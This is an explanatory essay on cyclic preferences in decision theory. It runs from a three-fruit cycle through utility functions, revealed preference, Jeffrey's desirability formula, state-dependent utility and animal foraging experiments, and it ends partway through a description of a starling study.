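# Cyclic preferences and the objects of preference

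## A cycle among three fruits, and the basic terms

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices, and most of it assumes that a person's preferences can be ordered from better to worse. Cyclic preferences have no such order, because the person prefers each thing to the next and the last thing to the first. In the usual example, a person who is offered two fruits at a time chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over an orange, and an orange over an apple. If these choices show what the person prefers, each fruit ranks below another, so none is best.

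Fruit examples like this are common in teaching. Game Theory 101's page *The Transitivity Axiom* has the same loop with apples, bananas and cranberries, and the textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* takes "Would you prefer a banana to an apple?" as its fundamental question. Collins's *Utility* uses fruit to illustrate preferences that fit a simple scale, with 3 for a banana, 2 for an orange and 1 for an apple. No such scale fits the loop. Many decision theorists take this as a sign of a fault in the chooser, partly because such a person might pay for a series of trades that leaves them with the fruit they started with. But the fault may lie in the description, since the word "apple" may cover two different things, one that the person took in the first choice and another that they turned down in the last.

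### Preference relations and utility functions

A preference relation describes how an agent compares the members of a set, two at a time. The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines two other relations in terms of it. Strict preference, X ≻ Y, holds when X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X. Indifference, X ~ Y, holds when both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X. The three choices suggest A ≻ B ≻ O ≻ A, where A, B and O stand for apple, banana and orange.

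A weak preference relation is a ranking if it is complete and transitive. Completeness requires that for any X and Y in the set, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both), so that the agent can compare every pair. Transitivity requires that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Whether rational people must have complete preferences is open to doubt. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. This worry hardly arises with three fruits, and the person in the example can compare every pair anyway, but their preferences are not transitive.

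If weak preference is transitive, strict preference is too. Suppose X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z. Then X ≽ Z, by the transitivity of weak preference. If Z ≽ X also held, then together with X ≽ Y it would imply Z ≽ Y, which contradicts Y ≻ Z. So X ≻ Z. For the fruit, this means that A ≻ B and B ≻ O imply A ≻ O, but the last choice suggests O ≻ A.

A cycle is a closed chain of strict preferences. Every cycle violates transitivity, but some violations contain no cycle. An agent with A ≻ B, B ≻ O and A ~ O violates transitivity, but no chain of strict preferences leads from the orange back to the apple. Fishburn, a decision theorist, therefore defines nontransitive and cyclic relations separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses a broader definition, which counts a loop as cyclic if at least one of its links is strict, so this agent's preferences would be cyclic. The fruit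 cycle meets both definitions because all its links are strict.

A strict cycle also differs from intransitive indifference. Someone who cannot taste a single grain of sugar may be indifferent between neighbouring cups in a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain than the cup before, and still prefer the first cup to the last. This person's strict preferences all favour less sugar, so they never form a cycle.

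A utility function assigns a number to each member of the set so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. For a finite set, a utility function exists if and only if the weak preference relation is complete and transitive. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, lists this among the fundamental results that students prove in their first year.

The relation ≥ on numbers is complete and transitive, so any preference relation that a utility function represents must be too. To prove the converse, we can define X's score as the number of members of the set, including X itself, that X is at least as good as. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything Y is at least as good as, so X scores at least as high as Y. If X ≽ Y fails, then Y ≽ X by completeness, so everything that counts towards X's score also counts towards Y's. Y itself counts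 towards Y's score but not X's, so Y scores higher. The scores are therefore a utility function.

If a fruit's score is the number of fruits it is at least as good as, including itself, then for someone who prefers apple to banana, banana to orange, and apple to orange, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. For the person with the cycle, every fruit scores 2. Equal scores would represent indifference among the three, but this person is not indifferent. No other numbers can represent the cycle either, because they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(O) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

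Daniel Hausman gives a more everyday version of the argument in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. An agent, Jill, lists her alternatives on lined paper, with better ones in higher rows and equally good ones in the same row, and then numbers the rows from the bottom up. Completeness ensures that she can place every alternative, and transitivity ensures that she never has to write one in two different rows. With the fruit cycle, she writes the banana below the apple and the orange below the banana, but she also prefers the orange to the apple, so she has to write the apple again below the orange.

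The numbers represent only the order of preference. Collins's 3, 2 and 1 could be replaced with 100, 7 and −2 without implying that the banana is any more delicious. Hausman stresses that utility in this sense only marks a position in a ranking and is neither pleasure nor usefulness. Infinite sets must also meet a condition called continuity, but any finite set meets it automatically, so the problem with the cycle among three fruits is only one of order.

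### From three choices to a cyclic preference

All of this concerns preferences, but so far the person has only made choices. A preference is a comparative judgement, while a choice is an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists think of preferences as judgements that explain choices. The rival view, revealed preference theory, goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice and so avoid appealing to mental states.

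Hausman has a good case against equating preference with choice. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, when he could in fact still elope with her. If choice defines preference, then he preferred death to eloping with her. He actually preferred eloping, but falsely believed it was impossible. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as a preference that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico.

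So the step from three choices to A ≻ B ≻ O ≻ A needs some assumptions:

- The choices express strict preferences.
- The preferences did not change between one choice and the next.
- "Apple" names the same object each time, and so do "banana" and "orange".

The choices may not express preferences. The person might have mistaken the banana for wax and so taken the apple. Someone indifferent among all three fruits might also toss a fair coin for each choice. The three choices then have eight equally likely patterns, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so a person with no strict preferences will look cyclic a quarter of the time. Hausman raises a related objection to revealed preference theory when he asks how anyone who has seen only a few choices from a pair could tell preference from indifference. Repeating each choice many times would reveal the coin tossing, but it would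 also leave more time for tastes to change.

A single change of taste can produce the pattern. Suppose the person ranks apple over banana over orange during the first two choices, then moves the orange to the top before the third. The person has a consistent ranking at every moment, and the cycle appears only when an observer combines choices from different moments into one relation. Economists commonly assume that preferences stay fixed, but Hausman sees nothing irrational in changing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences cites the correlation between blood sugar and feeding behaviour as part of its case that preferences do change.

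Revealed preference theory does not remove these difficulties. If preference is defined as a pattern in choices, the first assumption is almost automatically true, but the theorist still has to decide which choices to pool and which of the chosen things to treat as the same option.

The cycle depends on the assumption that "apple" names the same object each time. If we drop that assumption and call the apple refused in the last choice A′, the same choices give A ≻ B ≻ O ≻ A′, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit. The three choices therefore no longer rule out a utility function. But the set now has four members and six pairs, and nobody has seen the person choose between A and O, between B and A′, or between A and A′. A utility function over the four exists only if those comparisons fit the same order.

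The same behaviour can sometimes be described as a change in preference or as a change in the object preferred. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* imagines preferring a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and paying a dollar to swap every Saturday and every Monday. The preference changes twice a week if the objects are just "green shirt" and "red shirt", but it never changes if they are "green shirt on a Saturday", "red shirt on a Monday" and so on. Both descriptions also work for anyone who wants an apple before lunch and an orange after it.

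### Names for the things in the ranking

A menu is the set of options on offer in one choice. The menus in the example are {A, B}, {B, O} and {O, A}. Each pair of fruits appears on only one menu, so the person never reverses a choice between the same two fruits. But the cyclic preference gives no guidance about a bowl that holds all three, because for each fruit the bowl contains another that the person chose over it in a pair: the orange over the apple, the apple over the banana, and the banana over the orange. Any pick from the bowl therefore breaks a standard condition on choice, known as property α, by which an option chosen from a larger menu must also be among those chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it.

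An object type is a kind of thing, such as "an apple", described without saying when or in what circumstances someone has it, or what they have it instead of. People mostly talk about preferences between object types, but these descriptions often leave out too much to determine which one someone prefers. Hausman reports that he has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer", because his choice depends on the hour, the weather and what he is eating. He thinks the theory should rank fuller descriptions, such as drinking coffee rather than beer at seven in the morning with cereal, and he treats "a preference for beer" as shorthand.

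An outcome is whatever the theory treats as the thing being ranked. Ideally its description includes "everything that matters to the agent", a phrase Hausman takes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. For the person with the fruit, an outcome might be eating an apple at noon after eating one at eleven. Theorists usually use coarser descriptions. The LessWrong commenter's example is a decision with two outcomes, getting $10 and losing $5, which leaves out everything else about how the world could end up. That is harmless as long as nothing left out affects how much the agent wants the money. By the same test, "eating an apple" is an adequate description of an outcome for a person who cares only about the kind of fruit. For that person, object type and outcome are the same, and if the choices express steady preferences, those preferences really are cyclic.

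The agent's state is their circumstances at the time of choice, such as whether they are hungry or already have an orange. The state can change while the apple on offer stays the same, and an outcome may or may not include the state. A history is a complete course of events over time, including the agent's own choices. If we consider only the fruit, three choices between two options each give eight possible histories, such as "apple, then banana, then orange". Redescription splits one outcome into several by adding detail of any of these kinds, as in the move from A to A and A′.

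Utility theory's common examples describe options in less detail than its defenders sometimes do. In an essay on inconsistent preferences, niplav (2023) complains that the options in these examples are sets of fruits or other small, easily handled objects, while proponents of the theory, when pressed, talk about histories of the whole universe.

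## What preferences are about: things, outcomes, histories or propositions

Decision theorists largely agree on what a ranking is, but they study rankings of different things. Economists who study shoppers use rankings of baskets of goods, while the best-known theories of choice under uncertainty use rankings of lotteries, acts or propositions. According to the survey entry *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, the most influential theorems about utility differ in their "constraints and ontologies", meaning the conditions on preferences and the objects of those preferences. All of them forbid cycles among their own objects, so whether the person with the fruit breaks the rules depends partly on what we think they were choosing between.

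### Goods and what people do with them

Consumer theory comes closest to the fruit example. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe the consumer as an individual "contemplating and choosing quantities of various goods". Economists write each bundle of goods as a list of quantities, one for each good. If the goods are apples, bananas and oranges, in that order, then (2, 0, 1) is two apples and an orange. The person in the example chooses between (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

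This notation lets economists infer a lot from a few observations. For instance, if preferences are monotone, a bundle with more of one good and no less of any other is always better, so economists can infer that a consumer prefers two apples to one without asking. Monotonicity doesn't rank the three bundles in the cycle, because none of them contains another. The notation also can't distinguish one apple from another. If the three choices express steady preferences over bundles, those preferences are cyclic.

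Ranking bundles is problematic because people usually want goods for what they can do with them. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences illustrates this with coffee and tea. Nobody prefers coffee to tea as such, but a consumer may prefer drinking it and a merchant may prefer stocking it. A shopkeeper who drinks only tea may order coffee for the shop because it sells better. If we recorded only the goods, this person would seem to prefer coffee to tea and tea to coffee at the same time. The current version of the entry has a similar example, in which someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether they want warmth, a shelter or a sculpture.

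Some economists have kept goods as the objects of preference and added an account of their uses. Dietrich and List credit Lancaster (1966) with the idea that preferences over consumer goods depend on the goods' characteristics. Lancaster and others also paired goods with "household production functions", which describe what a household gets out of the goods it buys. These functions are very hard to determine, which the encyclopedia entry gives as a reason many people find it simpler to rank states of the world directly.

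Another repair is to divide the goods more finely. In *Theory of Value* (1959), the economist Gérard Debreu distinguishes goods by their physical description, by the date and place of delivery and, under uncertainty, by the event on which delivery depends. An apple today and an apple tomorrow are then two goods, and so are an apple delivered if it rains and an apple delivered if it stays dry. The person with the fruit makes their three choices at different times, so the choices involve six different goods. To get the cycle back, we have to assume that a few minutes make no difference to how much the person wants a fruit, which is probably true of most people. But dates, places and events do not distinguish drinking coffee from selling it, and they leave out what the person turned down.

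Arrow requires a description to include everything that matters to the agent, but he gives no fixed list of details. Hausman points out in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that if the description included less than this, preferences would change with the context. The description of a meal therefore needs to include the date only if the agent cares when they eat.

Hausman's shorthand about beer stands for a comparison between two complete states of the world, one in which he drinks a beer and one in which he does not. But shorthand like this can stand for more than one comparison, as in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example of someone who would rather have a dog than a cat. This may mean that they prefer a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. It may also mean that they prefer both animals to the cat alone, if they already have a cat, or the dog alone to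 both, if they already have a dog.

Some logicians always read "p is better than q" as "p without q is better than q without p", so preferring an apple to a banana means preferring an apple and no banana to a banana and no apple. This still leaves open whether one also has an orange, and everything else about the situation. Anyone who joins three such judgements into a cycle assumes that these unstated details are the same in all three, or that they don't matter.

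The philosopher Johanna Thoma thinks this creates a gap between decision theory and ordinary explanations of behaviour. People explain a choice by saying "she prefers beer", whereas the theory, as Thoma reads it, requires objects described in such detail that no context could change the preference. Hausman thinks she exaggerates the importance of an idealisation. That seems fair as long as the missing detail doesn't affect the choice, but with an apparent cycle we want to find out whether it does.

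### Lotteries, acts and their outcomes

In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theory, people have preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Lotteries make it possible to measure how much someone prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory illustrates this with a person who, for a holiday, prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose this person is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, so if Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

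This method needs a best and a worst outcome, and a cycle has neither. We could still try it with the apple as the best fruit and the orange as the worst, since the person prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the orange. Independence, one of the theory's axioms, implies that replacing a prize with a less preferred one never improves a lottery. The person also prefers the orange to the apple, so a lottery between the two should never get better as the chance of the apple rises from 0 to 1. Yet the lottery goes from a certain orange, which the person ranks below the banana, to a certain apple, which the person ranks above it.

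The theorem takes the list of outcomes as given and does not limit how much detail they contain, so anyone who applies it can count either "an apple" or "an apple at noon, after another apple at eleven" as an outcome. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* settles the level of detail with a definition close to Arrow's demand. A final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and a prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes.

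Most choices, unlike lotteries, do not come with known probabilities. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the agent therefore ranks acts. An act assigns an outcome, which Savage calls a "consequence", to every state of the world. States are things the agent is unsure about and cannot control, such as the weather. Going for a stroll without an umbrella is an act whose consequence is a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. Savage attaches desires to consequences and beliefs to states, and shows how to recover both from a sufficiently rich set of preferences among acts.

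Savage's theory requires the agent to rank consequences in the same way whatever the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this fails for "I drink lemonade this weekend", because lemonade is better on hot days than on cold ones. The consequence has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather", and it may also have to mention the friend who shares the lemonade. But Savage also asks the agent to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, including the impossible one that assigns hot-weather lemonade to a cold weekend. Arrow's demand is therefore a problem for Savage, because the more of what matters he puts into the consequences, the more impossible acts the agent has to rank.

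### Propositions and Jeffrey's formula

Richard Jeffrey's theory, first published in 1965, avoids this problem by using only one kind of object, the proposition. A proposition is something that can be true or false, and philosophers commonly identify it with a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. "I get an apple" is the set of all worlds in which the speaker gets one. For Jeffrey, the weather, the consequences and the agent's own acts are all propositions. Agents rank only the propositions they consider possible, so they don't have to rank having hot-weather lemonade in the cold. One drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is that agents seem to assess their own acts from a third-person perspective, as further things that might turn out to be true.

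How much someone wants a proposition X to be true depends on how good each world in X is and on how likely that world is if X is true:

Des(X) = Σ P(w|X) · u(w)

The sum runs over the worlds w in X. The utility u(w) measures how good the agent considers w to be, and P(w|X) is the probability of w given X, which is P(w) divided by P(X). Des(X), the desirability of X, is therefore a weighted average of the utilities of the ways X could be true.

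Suppose there are only six worlds. In each, the person gets exactly one fruit, either good or poor.

| World | P(w) | u(w) | P(w given the fruit) | Share of Des |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp apple | 0.30 | 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Mealy apple | 0.10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ripe banana | 0.30 | 8 | 0.60 | 4.8 |
| Bruised banana | 0.20 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Sweet orange | 0.05 | 9 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| Sour orange | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

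Adding up the shares gives 8 for "I get an apple", 6 for "I get a banana" and 5 for "I get an orange", so A ≻ B ≻ O, and A ≻ O. A sweet orange is better than a ripe banana, but the person prefers the banana because half of the oranges are sour. The orange is also the fruit they are least likely to get, but this doesn't lower its value, because the formula measures only how good things would be if they did get one.

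For the person to prefer the orange to the apple as well, 5 would have to be greater than 8. Other numbers would not help, because as long as P and u stay fixed, the formula gives each proposition one number, and "greater than" can't run in a cycle. If the three choices do express the person's preferences at the time, then either the propositions, the probabilities or the utilities changed between comparisons, or no such u exists.

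The probabilities might change because the person hears, after the second choice, that the apples are old, and now thinks that only one in four is crisp. The desirability of an apple falls to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, below the orange's 5, so the person takes the orange. Any chance of crispness below three in eight would have the same effect. The ranking was A ≻ B ≻ O before the news and is B ≻ O ≻ A after it. If offered the apple and the banana again, the person would now take the banana, which would reveal the change. A change in the utilities could produce the same three choices. If the person came to value a sweet orange at 17 instead of 9, the orange's desirability would rise to 9, above the apple's 8.

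Alternatively, the proposition may have changed. Suppose the person can see that the orange in the last choice is sweet. They then choose between "I get an apple", worth 8, and "I get a sweet orange", worth 9. P and u are the same as before, and the four propositions have the values 9, 8, 6 and 5. We could equally well say that the proposition is still "I get an orange" and that seeing the fruit raised the probability of a sweet one to 1, which also gives 9.

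An observer who sees only the choices cannot always decide between such explanations, and even a complete set of preferences may not be enough. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences fit Jeffrey's theory if they meet certain conditions, but the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ on which of two propositions is more likely.

If nothing changed and the person still has all three preferences, no u makes the formula fit. This can happen even to someone who ranks the worlds consistently. Suppose each fruit can turn out in three equally likely ways, with utilities of 2, 4 and 9 for the apple, 1, 6 and 8 for the banana, and 3, 5 and 7 for the orange. Suppose also that the person prefers whichever of two fruits is more likely to turn out better. The apple is better than the banana in five of the nine possible pairs of outcomes. The banana is also better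 than the orange in five of nine, and the orange is better than the apple in five of nine.

This person has a utility function over worlds and cyclic preferences over fruits. Jeffrey's formula gives all three fruits a desirability of 5, so someone who followed it would be indifferent among them. A ranking of worlds without cycles therefore guarantees preferences without cycles over kinds of fruit only if the person derives those preferences from the ranking by averaging, or by another rule that gives each kind a single number.

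The table simplifies Jeffrey's theory, which has no smallest propositions because any proposition can be split again, for instance by how a coin would land. His own formula averages over any division of X into incompatible cases and gives the same answer for every division. For example, the desirability of "I get an apple or a banana" is (0.4 × 8 + 0.5 × 6) / 0.9, or about 6.9, whether we average over the two fruits or over the four worlds.

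### Sobel on choices and valuations

The same approach leaves room for one kind of cycle. Sobel (1997), in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, distinguishes two things called preferences. Pairwise preferences are certain hypothetical choices, roughly what someone would choose if they could have only one of two things. Preferences "tout court" are relations among the agent's actual valuations. Sobel argues that rational pairwise preferences can cycle, but that preferences tout court cannot cycle at all. His "world-bayesian" theory accommodates both.

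The fruit table can show how this is possible. Suppose the person believes that the greengrocer offers apples against oranges only when the apples are old, and that an old apple has a one in four chance of being crisp. If offered each pair, they would choose an apple over a banana (8 against 6), a banana over an orange (6 against 5), and an orange over an apple (5 against 4). These hypothetical choices form a cycle, yet the person never changes their mind. The pair on offer is evidence about the fruit, so the desirability of "I get an apple" differs between the two offers that include an apple. The person's valuations at any one time are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle.

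Sobel also requires a rational action to be the object of a ratifiable choice, roughly one that still looks best to the agent once they have settled on it. He observes that a choice can fail this test because of troublesome beliefs or preferences. A person with a bowl of all three fruits would have no ratifiable choice if settling on any one of them made another look better.

### Whether anyone can rank whole histories

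Possible worlds include the whole past and future, so a theory that assigns values to worlds assigns them to complete histories. Such a theory makes sense of some behaviour that only looks cyclic. In the discussion under *a confusion about preference orderings*, one commenter imagines someone who wants to travel endlessly from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back to Chicago. This person seems to prefer each city to the one before if the objects of preference are cities, but if the objects are histories, they rank a life of travel above a life in one place, which may be wasteful but involves no contradiction.

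Another commenter points out that "It's Friday" does not pick out a set of histories, because the same history contains Fridays and other days. One reply is that it does so relative to a particular person and time. "I get an apple" also needs a person and a time. Once we supply the time, the apples in the first and last choices belong to different propositions, as they would in Debreu's scheme. The two propositions may well be equally desirable, but the theory does not guarantee it.

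In the post, nostalgebraist rejects complete histories as the objects of preference, objecting that nobody ever faces a choice between two full specifications of the rest of their life, and that people have no felt preferences over such things. To compare two whole lives, nostalgebraist would have to calculate, by combining preferences about the individual events within them, which are the preferences people actually feel and use. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly criticizes possible worlds as cognitively unrealistic, though it grants their generality and "logical beauty". It suggests smaller alternatives that cover every aspect under consideration, but not every aspect that someone might have considered.

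nostalgebraist also thinks that a theory of preferences over histories says very little. If the labels A and B stand for entire histories, everything that happens in them is hidden inside the labels. Someone's preferences could look completely different from one moment to the next without breaking any rule that the theory can state. All that remains is a set with a relation on it, and perhaps an argument about whether the relation should be transitive.

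The commenter who defends histories replies that people do have preferences over them, mostly indifference. Take two histories in which someone gets $100, and which differ only in the state of the universe five billion years ago. Nobody feels a preference between them, but most people find their indifference as obvious as their preference for $100 over $10. We can group histories between which the agent is indifferent and treat each group as a single outcome, which leaves a short list of ordinary options. The commenter compares this with probability theory, which people use perfectly well even though it allows propositions far too specific for anyone to think about.

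This is a good answer to the complaint about usability, but groups based on indifference do not quite match the kinds of fruit. The person in the table is far from indifferent between a crisp apple and a mealy one, so those two worlds belong in different groups. To get a value for "an apple", we have to average over worlds that the person values differently, as Jeffrey does. That value depends on the person's beliefs as well as their tastes, so it changes when they hear that the apples are old.

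nostalgebraist and the commenter also differ on which preferences to start from. nostalgebraist starts with felt preferences about particular events and would calculate preferences over histories from them. If the felt preferences among fruits are cyclic, there are no numbers for the fruits to use in that calculation. The commenter starts with a ranking of histories and derives preferences among fruits from it. The commenter treats any cycle among the fruits as a sign that we have grouped the histories badly or that the agent has no such ranking.

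The commenter largely concedes that the theory requires little. Transitivity has practical consequences only for agents whose preferences have some further structure, in particular agents whose most recent choices do not affect what they want next. The commenter thinks realistic agents have this structure. If the person with the fruit cares only about the kind of fruit they get, their histories fall into three groups and the cycle is real. But if any detail may divide a group, transitivity excludes hardly anything. The three choices alone do not show which differences the person cares about, so someone has to find that out separately.

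## Cycles that vanish when the agent's circumstances are described

Someone may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after dinner, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) uses this example to explain that consistency only matters if the chooser and the options stay the same between choices, and here dinner changes the chooser. Eating may also change the person with the fruit, if they eat each fruit when they choose it. In that case we can keep calling the fruits "apple", "banana" and "orange", and add the missing detail to our description of the person.

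### A utility function for fruit and state

A state-dependent utility function assigns a number, u(fruit, state), to each combination of a fruit and a state. Here the state is the agent's own condition, which the agent knows. Economists also use the term for cases like Savage's lemonade, where the state is something the agent is unsure about, such as the weather.

Suppose an agent values an apple at 3, a banana at 2 and an orange at 1, but values any fruit it has eaten in the previous two days at 2.5 less. If b(f) is the base value of a fruit f, and s is the set of fruits eaten in the previous two days, then:

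u(f, s) = b(f) if f is not in s, and b(f) − 2.5 if it is

Every day someone offers the agent two fruits, and it eats the one it values more. The offers are {A, B}, {B, O} and {O, A}, and then the same three again. The agent has eaten no fruit before the first day.

| Day | Eaten in the previous two days | Offer | Values | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | {A, B} | A 3, B 2 | A |
| 2 | A | {B, O} | B 2, O 1 | B |
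| 3 | A, B | {O, A} | O 1, A 0.5 | O |
| 4 | B, O | {A, B} | A 3, B −0.5 | A |
| 5 | O, A | {B, O} | B 2, O −1.5 | B |
| 6 | A, B | {O, A} | O 1, A 0.5 | O |

On day 7, as on day 4, the agent has just eaten a banana and an orange, and the offer is the same, so days 4 to 6 repeat forever. An observer who records only the kinds of fruit will see the agent choose the apple over the banana, the banana over the orange, and the orange over the apple in every round.

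But in every state the agent ranks all three fruits by their numbers, so its ranking is transitive. On day 1 the ranking is A ≻ B ≻ O. After one apple it is B ≻ O ≻ A, and after an apple and a banana it is O ≻ A ≻ B.

The example depends on the size and duration of the penalty. If the penalty were less than 2, the difference between the base values of an apple and an orange, the agent would take the apple on day 3. It would also take the apple if the penalty lasted only one day, since it last ate an apple two days earlier.

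The agent doesn't lose anything by choosing this way. If we can add up the daily values, each round of three days gives it 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and no other plan could give it more. A round of three different fruits is worth at most 6. A round with a repeated fruit has base values that add up to at most 8, for apple, banana and apple, and the 2.5 penalty for the repeat reduces this to at most 5.5.

*What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) gives a similar example in which even the menu stays the same. Bob chooses from salad, sliced peaches and steak at a conference, and there is enough food for him to queue twice more. He takes the steak, then the salad, then the peaches. His choices look odd only if we forget what he has already eaten.

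### How to tell this agent from one with a true cycle

An agent with a true cycle among kinds of fruit prefers an orange to an apple whatever it has eaten, while the agent in the table prefers the orange only if it has recently eaten an apple. We can therefore tell them apart by offering each agent {O, A} before it has eaten anything. The agent with the true cycle takes the orange, and the state-dependent agent takes the apple because it values the apple at 3 and the orange at 1.

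Changing the order of the offers isn't enough to remove the apparent cycle if they then repeat without a break. Suppose they come in the order {O, A}, {B, O}, {A, B}. The state-dependent agent takes the apple, the banana and the apple, which fits the ranking A ≻ B ≻ O. But on day 4 it takes the orange over the apple, because it has eaten a banana and an apple in the previous two days. It then takes the banana over the orange and the apple over the banana, and this cycle of choices continues for as long as the offers repeat.

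A better experiment would give each agent no fruit for two days before each offer. The state-dependent agent will then always take the apple over the banana, the banana over the orange and the apple over the orange. The agent with the true cycle will still choose cyclically.

This works because the fast puts the agent in the same state s before every choice. A cycle within one state would require the impossible ordering u(A, s) > u(B, s) > u(O, s) > u(A, s). So if a cycle persists when we hold s fixed, either s leaves out something the agent cares about, or the agent has no utility function of this kind. It can be hard to know what to hold fixed. If the agent got tired of a fruit for ten days instead of two, a two-day fast would not restore the agent to the same state, and we might wrongly conclude that the agent had a true cycle.

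### Freshness, possessions and a taste for movement

The hidden variable can also be a property of the fruit. Suppose a shopper, Beatriz, trades some oranges for grapes, and moments later trades some grapes to someone else for oranges. Alphonso, who has been watching, tells her that she is irrational and that anyone could exploit her until her grocery budget ran out. Beatriz replies that she prefers fruit that will keep for more than seven days, and that she is trading away the fruit that won't.

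If we sort both kinds of fruit by whether they will keep, each trade replaces worse fruit with better fruit. A utility function that assigns 1 to fruit that will keep and 0 to the rest fits both trades. The quantities matter too, because if Beatriz got back more oranges than she had given away, there would be nothing to explain.

An observer who can record only "grapes" and "oranges" cannot check whether an agent obeys the axioms of utility theory without knowing how the agent divides up outcomes. Some people conclude from cases like this that nobody can, but Alphonso could look at the fruit, or offer Beatriz fresh grapes for equally fresh oranges and then the opposite trade. If she eagerly accepted both, freshness would not be the explanation.

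What the agent already holds can have the same effect as what it has eaten. Suppose the person with the three choices is collecting fruit for a salad. They take an apple, then a banana, and then an orange because they already have an apple. In the notation for bundles, where (1, 0, 0) is one apple, they have chosen:

- (1, 0, 0) over (0, 1, 0)
- (1, 1, 0) over (1, 0, 1)
- (1, 1, 1) over (2, 1, 0)

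These are six different bundles, so there is no cycle among them. A utility function that mainly counts the kinds of fruit in the basket, and slightly favours apples over bananas and bananas over oranges, fits all three choices. We don't need a separate state here, because the final basket includes what the person held before. Emptying the basket before each offer would show whether the salad explained the choices.

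Someone may also enjoy moving around, like the traveller who circles between Chicago, New York and San Francisco. Another traveller might want to be in Alaska when she is in Boston, in Boston when she is in California, and in California when she is in Alaska. We can give her a utility function over pairs of places, her current one and her next. It assigns 1 to each step of the circuit and 0 to staying put or going the other way.

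We can distinguish a taste for the circuit from a cyclic preference among the places by fixing where she starts and varying her options. Suppose she starts in Alaska. If she likes the circuit, she will choose California whenever it is available, because it is the next step. If her preferences among the places themselves are cyclic, she will stay in Alaska rather than go to Boston, and go to California rather than stay. But if she must leave for either Boston or California, she will choose Boston. All three choices start from Alaska, so no function of her current place and her next one can fit them.

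The two cases also differ in how the person would treat unused tickets. Someone with a cycle among destinations has a reason to swap a Boston ticket for an Alaska ticket, the Alaska ticket for a California ticket, and the California ticket for a Boston ticket, without leaving home. Someone who likes the circuit has no reason to make these swaps, because she enjoys the travelling itself.

### Hunger and history in animal experiments

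Biologists face the same problem when they study how animals choose food. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, note that the few early tests of rational choice in animals all found violations. Honeybees and grey jays, for instance, violated transitivity when their options differed in two respects.

In the jay experiment, twelve semi-tame wild birds hopped into wire tubes to collect raisins, which they carried off and hoarded. Going further into a tube presumably felt more dangerous. The jays could get one raisin at 28 cm, two at 42 cm or three at 56 cm, and each bird made 50 choices between each pair of options. All twelve took one raisin over two, and two over three, more than half the time. Most birds split their choices between one raisin and three about evenly. Three birds seemed to prefer the three raisins, but none of these preferences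 was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The jays therefore violated transitivity, but the experiment didn't establish a strict cycle. Their hoards grew during the tests, but this change of state is less likely to explain the result because the experimenter used all six possible orders of the three tests, with two birds for each order.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues think this kind of explanation could apply to many animal experiments. Researchers can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them repeatedly. If one set of options provides more food than another, animals given that set will be less hungry by the time the researchers compare their choices.

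They tested this idea on starlings that pecked coloured keys for food. One key gave five units of food after 10 seconds, and another gave two units after 4 seconds, so both gave half a unit per second of waiting. A third key, the decoy, gave a quarter of a unit per second. In one treatment it gave five units after 20 seconds, and in the other, one unit after 4 seconds. When the minute's pause between trials is included, the larger decoy fed the birds about four times as fast as the smaller one.

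The experiment tested whether the choice of decoy affected the birds' preference between the two better keys, not whether their preferences formed three-way cycles. If each key has a fixed value, the decoy should have no effect. The researchers first tested ten birds without a decoy key, giving them free food to imitate what each decoy would have provided. The birds preferred the five-unit key more strongly when they had less free food, so a change in intake was enough to shift their preferences.

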